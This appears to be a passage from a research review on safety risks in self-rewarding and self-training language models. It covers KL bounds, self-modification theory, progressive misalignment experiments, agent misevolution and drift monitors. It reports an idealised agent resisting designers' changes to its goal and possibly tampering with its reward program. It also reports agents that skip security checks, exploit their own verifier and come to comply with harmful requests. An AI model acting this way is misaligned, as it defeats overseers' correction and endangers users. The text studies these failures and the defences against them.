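Pinsker's inequality is somewhat loose, but the guarantee still fails under a sharper calculation. The table is for a model that starts with a 1% chance of answering a request harmfully. The last column gives the largest chance of a harmful answer that a KL limit of 0.02 per round actually allows, if every round uses its whole allowance to raise that chance.

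| Rounds | Upper limit from Pinsker's inequality | Largest chance the KL limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 21% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 77% |

This is the worst case, and ordinary training would probably use most of the limit on other changes. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and 0.02 is already a strict limit, averaging 0.00005 per token over a 400-token answer.

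#### Measuring from the original model

Measuring the limit from the original model avoids this accumulation. If $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0)$ stays below 0.02 in every round, the probability of any behaviour stays within 10 percentage points of its starting value. In the example, the chance of a harmful answer never exceeds 3.6%, however many rounds training lasts.

The same KL limit also restricts improvement. In the majority-voting experiment on the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, which requires an average KL of at least 0.23 on those problems. If a developer allowed the same KL on harmful requests, a 1% chance of a harmful answer could grow to about 13%. A very tight limit also prevents training from correcting unsafe behaviour the model began with.

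A developer could allow more movement on mathematics than on harmful requests, but this works only if the limit is measured on the right prompts. An average can hide a large change on a small share of the prompts. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, an average KL of 0.02 allows a KL of 2 on those prompts, where Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out any amount of change. If none of the prompts are harmful, the limit gives no guarantee about harmful requests.

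Adding a KL penalty doesn't automatically enforce a limit either. For a reward between 0 and 1, the exact solution is guaranteed to stay within a KL divergence of 0.02 from its reference model only if the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, is at least about 2.5. DPO runs often use 0.1, as the original self-rewarding run did. Many self-rewarding methods also replace the reference model in every round.

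### Would an agent choose to keep its goal?

An agent that can rewrite itself might protect its own goal without an outside limit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an idealised agent would do so.

At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. A utility function $u$ scores each step between 0 and 1, and each step's score is weighted by $\gamma$ times the weight of the step before. The designer cares about the weighted total under the agent's first utility function, $u_1$. How well the agent does by that measure depends on how it evaluates its possible futures.

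| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Future actions it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Those of its present policy | Rewriting its goal so that everything scores 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present policy | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Those of the policy it will really have | It keeps acting optimally by its first goal |

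Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the agent usually earns 0.6 per step but would earn only 0.1 per step once it no longer tried to win. The hedonistic agent expects a total of 10 with the rewrite and 6 without it, so it makes the change. The realistic agent scores both futures by chess results. It expects $0.6+0.9\times1=1.5$ with the rewrite and 6 without it, so it keeps its original utility function.

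The value that the realistic agent assigns to an action $a_t$ after a history $h$ is

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h\,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

Here $V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of the future under the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$, as scored by the present utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent now acts optimally by $u_1$. Choosing a successor that would do worse by $u_1$ in even one situation it might meet next has a lower value, so the agent chooses a successor that also acts optimally by $u_1$. The same argument then applies to that successor.

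The result implies that the realistic agent would preserve $u_1$ whether or not $u_1$ is any good. If the designers specified $u_1$ badly and tried to change it, the agent would resist. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program that reports its reward.

#### A loop with a changing judge

The theorem depends on an agent comparing possible successors and choosing one, which the model never does in self-rewarding training. Its judge scores answers, and DPO then changes the parameters without predicting how the next judge will score. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary reinforcement-learning updates as self-modification in their sense, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to this loop.

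The loop most resembles the ignorant agent, because no part of the procedure accounts for any side effect training has on the judge. Each new judge then applies its own standard, so the loop has no fixed standard for detecting a shift.

Suppose a judge scores each answer as its helpfulness plus $w$ times its safety, where $w$ starts at 2 and falls by 10% per round. At first, a safe answer beats one that is a point more helpful and a point less safe by one point. After seven rounds, $w$ has fallen to 0.96, so the less safe answer wins and DPO begins to train the model towards it. Each round changes the judge's standard only slightly, but the judge now prefers an answer that it originally scored lower.

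Keeping the original judge throughout would be closer to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. It would prevent this kind of drift but make the original judge's errors permanent. The judge would still evaluate answers one at a time, whereas the realistic agent evaluates the whole future behaviour of its successor.

#### When the agent makes mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption and let each choice fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the value the agent loses from step $t$ onwards, compared with an agent that never modified itself, is

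$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss grows because of discounting. Harm far in the future is given little weight today, so a self-modification that causes it can count as a tiny error, but the harm has its full size when it arrives. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at the fiftieth. By the sixty-seventh, it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

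Other imperfections don't compound. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. The loss from errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount factor also has a limit that doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited self-modification and no human correction, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do as badly as the worst case. But their result does show that a nearly perfect optimiser doesn't have nearly the same guarantee as a perfect one.

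The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), identified a logical problem with agents of this general kind. To trust a successor that also acts on proofs, the agent must know that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot establish this in general about its own proofs. Giving each successor a weaker formal system avoids the problem, but then the successors become weaker with every step. Fallenstein and Soares studied the same problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), with an emphasis on successors too capable for the agent to predict in detail. Self-rewarding training includes no such proofs, so it avoids the logical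 obstacle, but it doesn't address whether each successor can be trusted.

### How safe answers led to unsafe models

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang reported a large loss of safety in models that learned from their own output. They studied recursive self-distillation, in which no judge grades the output. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt with a short extra cue, while the student receives only the prompt and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The updated model then becomes the teacher.

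In the main experiments, the researchers used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely. The cue was a word of praise, an unrelated remark about liking owls or, as a control, an instruction not to help. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which appeared in training.

When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with the word of praise as the cue rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When the student wrote them, compliance with the same cue reached 47–57%. Under the control cue, scores fell or stayed close to those of the starting model.

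The effect was stronger in larger models. Among six sizes of Qwen3, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue in their prompt, which gives self-distillation a stronger training signal.

A further experiment replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, which was another language model instructed to be friendly, accept refusals and never ask for exceptions. Compliance by Qwen3 14B still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The fixed-cue models' scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

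#### Why repetition matters

Two further experiments isolate the effect of replacing the teacher. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the starting models on the first teacher's safe answers. In the other, they ran self-distillation but kept the original model as teacher throughout. Compliance did not rise in either case, so training on safe, self-written answers was not enough to cause the failure. The teacher also had to change along with the student.

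Repeated self-training can amplify a small effect. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, and a cue adds 0.3 to the log-odds of compliance. A student that matches a fixed teacher levels off at 6.6% compliance. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue adds another 0.3 in each round, and compliance reaches 51% after ten rounds.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the word of praise or the remark about owls to the starting models' prompts left their compliance about the same or lowered it. The cue's effect must therefore have changed during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, which often determine whether a model refuses or helps. They hypothesize that the cue slightly disturbs those tokens and that repetition amplifies the disturbance.

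#### What the numbers measure

The 94% and 97% figures come from near the worst points of their runs. Long training made the models produce nonsense, so the researchers excluded any version with more than 5% broken answers. From the rest, they reported the epoch (one pass through the training prompts) with the highest combined score for harmful compliance on held-out questions from two benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to estimate how bad the problem can get, but a developer can't use it to predict how unsafe a model would be after an ordinary number of rounds.

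The training prompts also mattered. In exploratory runs, randomly generated harmless prompts did not lead to misalignment. Harmless prompts that the researchers chose for their likely effect did, with compliance of up to 83% for Qwen3 14B, so training on harmless prompts isn't necessarily safe. Mixing random harmless prompts with harmful ones gave only partial protection. When harmful prompts made up a quarter of the mixture and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance still reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4.

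Self-grading could behave differently from self-distillation, because a judge that recognised a harmful answer would give it a low score and so push the model away from it. Self-distillation has no such check. But a self-judging loop also replaces the source of its training signal in every round, which was the feature that mattered in the experiment. The experiment is a good reason to test self-rewarding models for this failure, but it doesn't show that they have it.

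### Losing safety while learning other skills

Self-training can also make a model less safe when the training tasks are unrelated to safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested published models before and after several kinds of self-training. They included models from Absolute Zero, which learn from programming tasks they set themselves, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had practised planning in environments it had created. All of these models scored lower on safety tests after self-training.

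Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero procedure on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps to see when the loss occurred. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, drifted downwards during training, with no sign that a single step caused the decline. They also report that safety fell even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

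Absolute Zero takes its reward from a code executor, so a biased judge could not have caused this decline. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning, where training Llama 2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code made them easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. In both cases, training on one skill probably overwrote some of what the model had learned about refusing. Some of the Absolute Zero models had only been pretrained, so they had little safety training to lose. Their measured safety still fell, but this is weaker evidence about whether deliberate alignment survives.

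Shao and colleagues gave one of the trained Absolute Zero models a short course of safety training, but this raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

#### Changes outside the parameters

A system can become less safe without any change to the model's parameters. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies that succeeded. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as reference material and make its own decisions raised the rate to 66.9%.

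A guarantee that limits KL divergence from the original model would not have covered this change, because the model's probabilities for any given input stayed the same and only the input changed. To cover such a system, a developer would have to compare its answers with and without the accumulated memory.

Alignment can also be lost suddenly. In a simulated customer-service run of 100 rounds, the agent stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with success. The feedback may have been worse than real customers would give, since the published prompt tells the evaluator to give high scores only to a representative who lies about a product. Even so, the run shows that many rounds of safe behaviour do not guarantee that the next round will be safe.

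Later training doesn't always remove behavior a system has learned. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) with agents that could revise their own improvement procedure. Contaminated benchmark tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks. Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction.

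### Using a model's own answers to protect safety

Self-generated data can also improve safety. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, start from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Training for reasoning can weaken a model's refusals, and training on safe answers from another model can then damage its reasoning. ThinkSafe gets the safe answers from the model itself, in three steps:

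1. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful prompts with an added instruction that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. It answers ordinary prompts without the instruction.
2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, discards every answer it considers unsafe.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, without the added instruction.

The table gives results for two small Qwen3 models. Lower is better in every row except the last.

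| Measure | 0.6B before | 0.6B after | 1.7B before | 1.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 68.4% | 40.4% | 52.7% | 28.7% |
| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 66.5% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 9.6% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 52.8% | 38.0% | 51.1% | 29.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.2% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Average reasoning score | 45.0% | 44.0% | 64.9% | 64.4% |

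The models lost little of their reasoning ability and rarely refused harmless requests, but they remained far from safe. In one comparison, training on outside answers worked worse than training on the model's own. Training on SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers from a larger model, lowered the 0.6B model's reasoning score to 39.9% and raised its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT to 72.8%.

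ThinkSafe and progressive misalignment both train a model so that its behavior without a cue becomes more like its behavior with one, but their cues push in different directions. ThinkSafe's instruction asks for a refusal, much like the control cue that left compliance unchanged or lower in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. ThinkSafe also freezes the model that writes the answers and uses an outside classifier to check them. Because the methods differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the two papers which difference matters most, although the frozen-teacher experiment suggests that freezing helps.

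#### A bound that need not grow

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the filter shifts the answers ThinkSafe trains on. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's answers to an ordinary prompt. Removing the rejected answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the distribution closest to the original model among all those that contain only accepted answers. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\log\alpha$, and the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most $1-\alpha$ between the two.

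If the classifier accepts 98% of answers, the KL is about 0.02, as in the earlier example. Pinsker's inequality would allow a change of 10 percentage points, but here the change is at most 2. Repeating the step on ordinary prompts would not increase the change if the classifier stayed the same and fine-tuning were exact, because the classifier would accept every answer the model gave after the first pass, leaving nothing for a second pass to remove.

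Real fine-tuning is not exact, so small errors could still build up over repeated passes, and Lee and colleagues ran only one. The bound covers ordinary prompts, where the model answers without the extra instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction also changes which safe answers are most likely, and repeating it with an updated model could move the answers further each time. The protection also depends on the external classifier. If the classifier systematically accepts some kind of harmful answer, ThinkSafe will train the model on it.

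Other work suggests that ordinary training need not erode safety. Goel (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimated the safety risk throughout fine-tuning and restricted updates based on that estimate. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed aligned when trained on either harmless or deliberately harmful data, and still performed competitively on their main tasks. Goel's models learned from supplied datasets instead of their own graded answers, so the result doesn't show whether the method would keep models aligned over many self-rewarded rounds.

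The safety experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to testing self-grading itself, and the average grade rose slightly. That is mildly encouraging, but the training prompts were about safety, so safety was directly relevant to the judge's grades in every round. An average can also rise while answers to a small group of requests get worse. A harder test would train on everyday prompts for many rounds and measure compliance with harmful requests after each round.

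## Which gaps can be closed, and what does closing them require?

CREAM and Meta-Rewarding try to reduce grading errors using only the model's own outputs. Other remedies use outside inputs, such as a program that checks answers, people who choose between answers, or data saved from before the first round. These inputs close different gaps. For example, a program can correct a wrong grade on an arithmetic problem, but it can't determine which of two groups of users a model should serve.

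### Why checking can be easier than answering

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines a few numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6, 7 and 25 and a target of 139, there are 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, although many of them are equivalent. Checking a proposed solution, such as 25 × 6 − 7 − 4, takes three steps of arithmetic.

Song and colleagues (2024) called this difference the generation-verification gap. It matters for self-rewarding training because a model that checks answers better than it writes them can pick out its own good answers and learn from them.

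A short calculation shows how much this can help. For a given puzzle, let $q$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. A verifier accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If $q'$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct ($q=0.2$), and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers ($a=0.9$) and 10% of the incorrect ones ($b=0.1$). Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 20% to 69%. If $a=b$, filtering doesn't change accuracy. The ratio $a/b$ therefore matters more than the verifier's overall accuracy. A verifier that rejected everything would judge 80% of these answers correctly but leave nothing to train on.

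A second pass would raise accuracy to 95% if the verifier's errors were independent between passes. If the verifier accepts the same wrong answers each time, the second pass removes none of them and accuracy stays at 69%. Stronger optimisation could then lower accuracy by moving the model towards those answers.

A program that checks a property exactly avoids this problem for that property. Examples from He and colleagues, besides puzzles, include a program that tests a proposed integral by evaluating it at sample points and the proof assistant Lean, which can check in seconds a proof that took a person years to find. Training doesn't alter these checkers, so their reliability stays constant as the model improves.

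#### When the model is its own verifier

He and colleagues also tested whether a model could check its own solutions. They trained two small pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote a solution, then read a verification prompt and judged the solution correct or incorrect, and that judgment was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with a confidence reward based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens.

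The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which the researchers interpret as the model starting to exploit its own verifier. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Even a verifier that is often wrong can help, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts the researchers tried. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. Instruction tuning had therefore already supplied some of the outside input.

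He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward and argue that external verifiers don't degrade. But in this experiment the model being trained judged its own answers, so their argument applies only when the verifier is a separate program. They tested one puzzle and two model sizes, and they don't prove a theorem to support the result. The result is good evidence that self-checking can work better than confidence as a reward when the question fully determines whether an answer is correct.

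DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from 2025, also uses self-verification to supply rewards, but its verifier is trained. A trained verifier can assess arguments that no program can parse, but it inherits the errors in its training data, so a developer needs an independent way to check its verdicts.

#### Rewards from existing text

Ordinary text can also supply an external reward. RPT, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an unlabelled document. DuPO has the model reconstruct the original input from its own output and rewards it for accuracy.

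Every new document can add information that the starting model lacked, so these methods relax the limit that the data-processing inequality places on a closed loop. They also need no new preference labels. But a correct prediction shows only that the model knows what someone wrote, and people write many things they wouldn't want an assistant to say.

### Where a checker needs a human standard

As with the condolence letters, no program can determine which of two wedding toasts is better. Judging toasts may still be easier than writing them, since many people recognise a good joke that they couldn't have written. But the correct verdict depends on the couple, and no program can compute what they find funny from the text.

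Technical tasks can also depend on a human standard. A proof checker checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement captures the original question. Likewise, a program can pass every test and still do something its user didn't want.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025, on both checkable and open-ended tasks. The model acts as critic of its own open-ended answers, and training keeps updating the critic on the checkable tasks. These updates use an outside standard, which the original self-rewarding loop lacks.

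The design depends on better judgment carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. Checkable tasks can correct a critic that overlooks errors in a calculation, and this might help it notice factual errors in an essay. But they can't correct a preference for flattering replies if flattery never affects the result of a check. Experiments with R-Zero gave conflicting results on whether mathematics training improves conversation, so this transfer needs to be tested directly. A useful test would compare the critic's judgments of open-ended answers with human rankings throughout a long run, with and without the updates on checkable tasks.

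### Fresh human choices in every round

People can supply the missing standard by choosing which outputs the next model learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves where this process leads. In its motivating case, an image generator offers four pictures, the user keeps one, and the kept pictures become training data.

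In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs, and a person chooses output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

For $K=2$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model is trained to reproduce the chosen outputs, without scores or rejected examples, yet its average reward rises in every round in which the outputs differ in reward. As $K$ grows, one round approaches the update $p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)e^{r(x)}$. After $t$ rounds of this limiting update, the result is the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta=1/t$.

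Ferbach and colleagues prove that the models converge to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. This is a stronger kind of result than convergence under a confidence reward, because the limit depends on what people chose. The earlier model leans slightly towards "Istanbul" as Turkey's capital. If people who see both answers pick Ankara 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point, then with $K=2$ the model's probability of answering Ankara rises as follows.

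| Rounds completed | Probability of "Ankara" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.91 |

The theorem assumes that one fixed reward describes everyone's choices and has an upper limit. The starting model must already produce the best outputs with positive probability, since selection can't introduce an output the model never produces. Each round of training must reproduce the chosen outputs exactly, as if the model had unlimited capacity and data.

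Even when these conditions hold, the limit can serve some people badly. Suppose users compare a firm recommendation with a neutral list of options, and 60% always choose the recommendation while 40% always choose the list. Together, their choices match a single reward that favours the firm recommendation by $\log 1.5$, so the model ends up giving only firm recommendations and the 40% never get what they want.

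The experiments used computed rewards instead of human choices. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the researchers rewarded pictures that an image classifier recognised with high confidence. The reward was not designed to favour any class, yet the class proportions became steadily more uneven when the model trained only on selected images. This result supports the mathematics of selection but provides little evidence of how well real human choices fit the formula. The experiments also included no language models.

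#### Saved data as an anchor

Ferbach and colleagues also study training on a mixture of selected outputs and reference data, which can be real data or outputs saved from the starting model. They prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ stays above its starting value, and that the KL divergence from the reference stays below a fixed bound no matter how many rounds follow.

The second result has a simple explanation that gives an even more useful limit. Let $s$ be the share of selected outputs in the training data. An output can win at most every comparison in which it appears, so selection multiplies its probability by at most $K$. If the current model makes an output at most $M$ times as likely as the reference does, the next model makes it at most $(1-s)+sKM$ times as likely. Starting from $M=1$, this factor never passes

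$$\frac{1-s}{1-Ks},\qquad\text{provided that } s<\frac1K.$$

With two candidates per comparison and one-third selected data, the limit is 2, so a kind of harmful answer that starts at 1% can never exceed 2%. The KL bound for the same mixture is $\log2$, about 0.69. Under Pinsker's inequality, that bound would allow a change of up to 59 percentage points.

This argument doesn't depend on who chooses the outputs, so it also covers a model that chooses among its own answers. Saved data could therefore keep harmful behaviour within a stated limit through any number of self-rewarded rounds, with the same advantage as a KL limit measured from the original model. This requires no new human labels if the starting model already meets the standard.

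This also puts a matching limit on improvement. In the same example, a correct answer that starts at 10% can't rise above 20%. With four candidates, as in the original recipe, the bound applies only if selected data makes up less than a quarter of the mixture. The saved data must also include the kinds of request the developer wants to protect.

The guarantee assumes that the trained model exactly matches the mixture, but real fine-tuning does not achieve this. The argument also fails for DPO, which makes rejected answers less likely as well as learning from chosen ones. A developer could test how far practical training departs from the limit by fine-tuning on such a mixture and measuring harmful behaviour after each round.

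#### When people's preferences move too

Ferbach and colleagues treat preferences as fixed, but people may come to like what a model often shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let both the model and the preferences change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. After each round, users' preferences move a little towards the average features of the model's new outputs, and the updated preferences determine which outputs users choose in the next round.

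Without reference data, an output with a large enough early advantage takes over. The model shows it more often, users come to prefer it more strongly, and their choices make it still more common. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially favoured them. When the users initially favoured cats, cats took over instead.

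Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data gives a single outcome that doesn't depend on the starting point. Their sufficient condition requires selected data to make up less than one-sixth of the mixture, and usually far less. The limit depends on $\tau$, which sets how sharply users favour the options they like better. At $\tau=1$, the permitted share is about 0.3%. At $\tau=5$, the value used in the main experiments, it is about one in ten billion.

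In the experiment, a mix of 90% real images and 10% selected ones kept the class proportions close to uniform for both starting preferences. This suggests that the system is stable with much less reference data than the theorem requires.

A single outcome isn't necessarily good, because it depends on the reference data. Wei and colleagues use this dependence to protect less common classes. They required four of the ten classes to each make up at least 8% of the output, and assigned higher costs to collecting images of those classes. A mixture with half uniform reference data cost 41,000 units per round but left all four classes below 8%. Their algorithm found a mixture that cost about 44,000 units and kept all four above 8%. Someone still has to choose which classes to protect and how much to protect them.

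### How many preference labels per round?

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proposes collecting new preference labels where the current ones are least informative. Each theoretical round uses just one label and has two steps:

1. The algorithm finds a way of answering that differs from the current model's in directions the existing labels don't cover. It samples one answer from each and obtains a preference between them.
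2. It collects all reward models that fit the labels reasonably well. It then chooses the language model with the largest improvement over the previous one under the least favourable of those rewards.

The second step helps prevent a bad update. Keeping the previous model is always an option, and it gives an improvement of zero under every reward. So if the true reward is among the candidates, the chosen model can't have a lower average reward than its predecessor. Its answers to a small group of requests can still be worse, even if the average doesn't fall.

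Jia measures regret, the total difference between the reward of the best possible model and the rewards of the models the algorithm chooses. Over $K$ rounds, regret is at most of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $\kappa$ is larger when some answer pairs have very one-sided preferences. Because this bound grows more slowly than $K$, the average regret per round tends to zero. A lower bound of order $d\sqrt K$ shows that no algorithm can improve much on this rate in the worst case.

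So one label per round is enough in theory, but only over a very large number of rounds. To guarantee that at least one model is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, the algorithm needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. Jia's experiments with LLaMA2-7B used a reward model with a linear layer on top of a frozen network, which gives $d=4{,}096$. Since $\kappa$ is at least 4, the formula gives at least about 27 billion labels at $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring unspecified constants.

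The experiments used 9,600 pairs, in 300 rounds of 32. The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests for the version that scores whole answers.

| Labels used | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| 3,200 | 52.7% | 69.0% |
| 6,400 | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| 9,600 | 57.1% | 71.8% |

These gains suggest that a few thousand labels can be useful, even though the theorem guarantees nothing without far more. But GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the tests measured correct answers rather than human preferences. Jia also kept the batch size at 32, so the results don't show how performance would change with only one or four labels per round.

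The theorem requires labels that follow the true reward, and a reward that is linear in features the algorithm already has. If GPT-4 supplies the labels, any guarantee applies to GPT-4's preferences. The algorithm has no independent standard if the labels come from the model being trained. The practical version also replaces the exact optimisation with gradient steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

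### Monitoring and stopping

A monitor that can reliably stop a bad run doesn't have to make training safe. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine a measure of drift, explicit constraints and an estimate of the risk that quality will fall. They tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per task.

Each cycle turns feedback on the last answer into a prompt for a better one. The paper calls the result an improved model but describes no change to the model's parameters. The experiment therefore tests repeated revision of answers and gives only indirect evidence about self-rewarding training.

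The drift measure, called the Goal Drift Index, compares current answers with the original ones:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}.$$

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of two answers, and the distributional part measures how a collection of such representations has moved. The structural part tracks features such as length and layout, and the lexical part tracks word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from human labels of drift on a small set of tasks. A run stops if the index passes 0.44.

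| Result | Programming | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality before | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.678 |
| Quality after | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.704 |
| Average drift index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |

The quality gains are encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards prevented any harm. The low drift scores also result partly from the stopping rule. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, although its count of 173 out of 189 supports the higher figure.

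#### Do the bounds concern alignment?

The Goal Drift Index measures change, which may be good or bad. Replacing "never take these medicines together" with "always take these medicines together" changes one word and reverses the advice. Turning a paragraph into a list can change the structural score greatly without affecting the meaning. Even the largest possible semantic change adds only 0.38 to the index, so it can't trigger the alarm unless another part of the index also rises.

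In the truthfulness results, the average index also stayed below its threshold, although the answers broke constraints 170 times, including 91 cases of fabrication. The explicit constraints caught failures that the drift index missed. They work best where someone can write an exact rule, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that many ethical properties are hard to specify this way. They also note that the index can't detect misalignment that was already in the original model.

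The risk estimate covers only quality, so a model could become less safe without changing it. The estimate comes from fitting a trend to past scores and calculating the probability that the next score will fall more than a set distance below the best so far. For example, if the best score is 0.80, the permitted drop is 0.05, the predicted score is 0.78 and the typical error is 0.03, the estimated risk is about 16%.

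A separate proposition bounds expected drift, but it assumes that drift can change only if the quality score changes. The bound therefore does not cover the failure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed, where compliance with harmful requests rose while scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall.

The proposition also includes the claim that drift grows at most with the square root of the number of cycles when quality has no upward or downward trend. That doesn't follow from the proof, which adds the absolute size of every change, so rises and falls in quality can't cancel. If changes have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, their average absolute size is about 0.04, and the sum after 100 cycles is about 4. Unless the constant linking quality to drift is very small, that gives no useful limit on an index that can't exceed 1.

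#### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Repeated checks add little if the monitor misses the same behaviours every time, just as agreement between judges is weak evidence when they make the same errors. A monitor built from the model being trained is likely to miss some behaviours consistently, and training may add to them.

Pu and colleagues warn that changing an improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier verification results. They also cite evidence that the scores a system uses to accept updates can rise while externally measured correctness falls. A monitor should therefore include some judgments that training can't alter.

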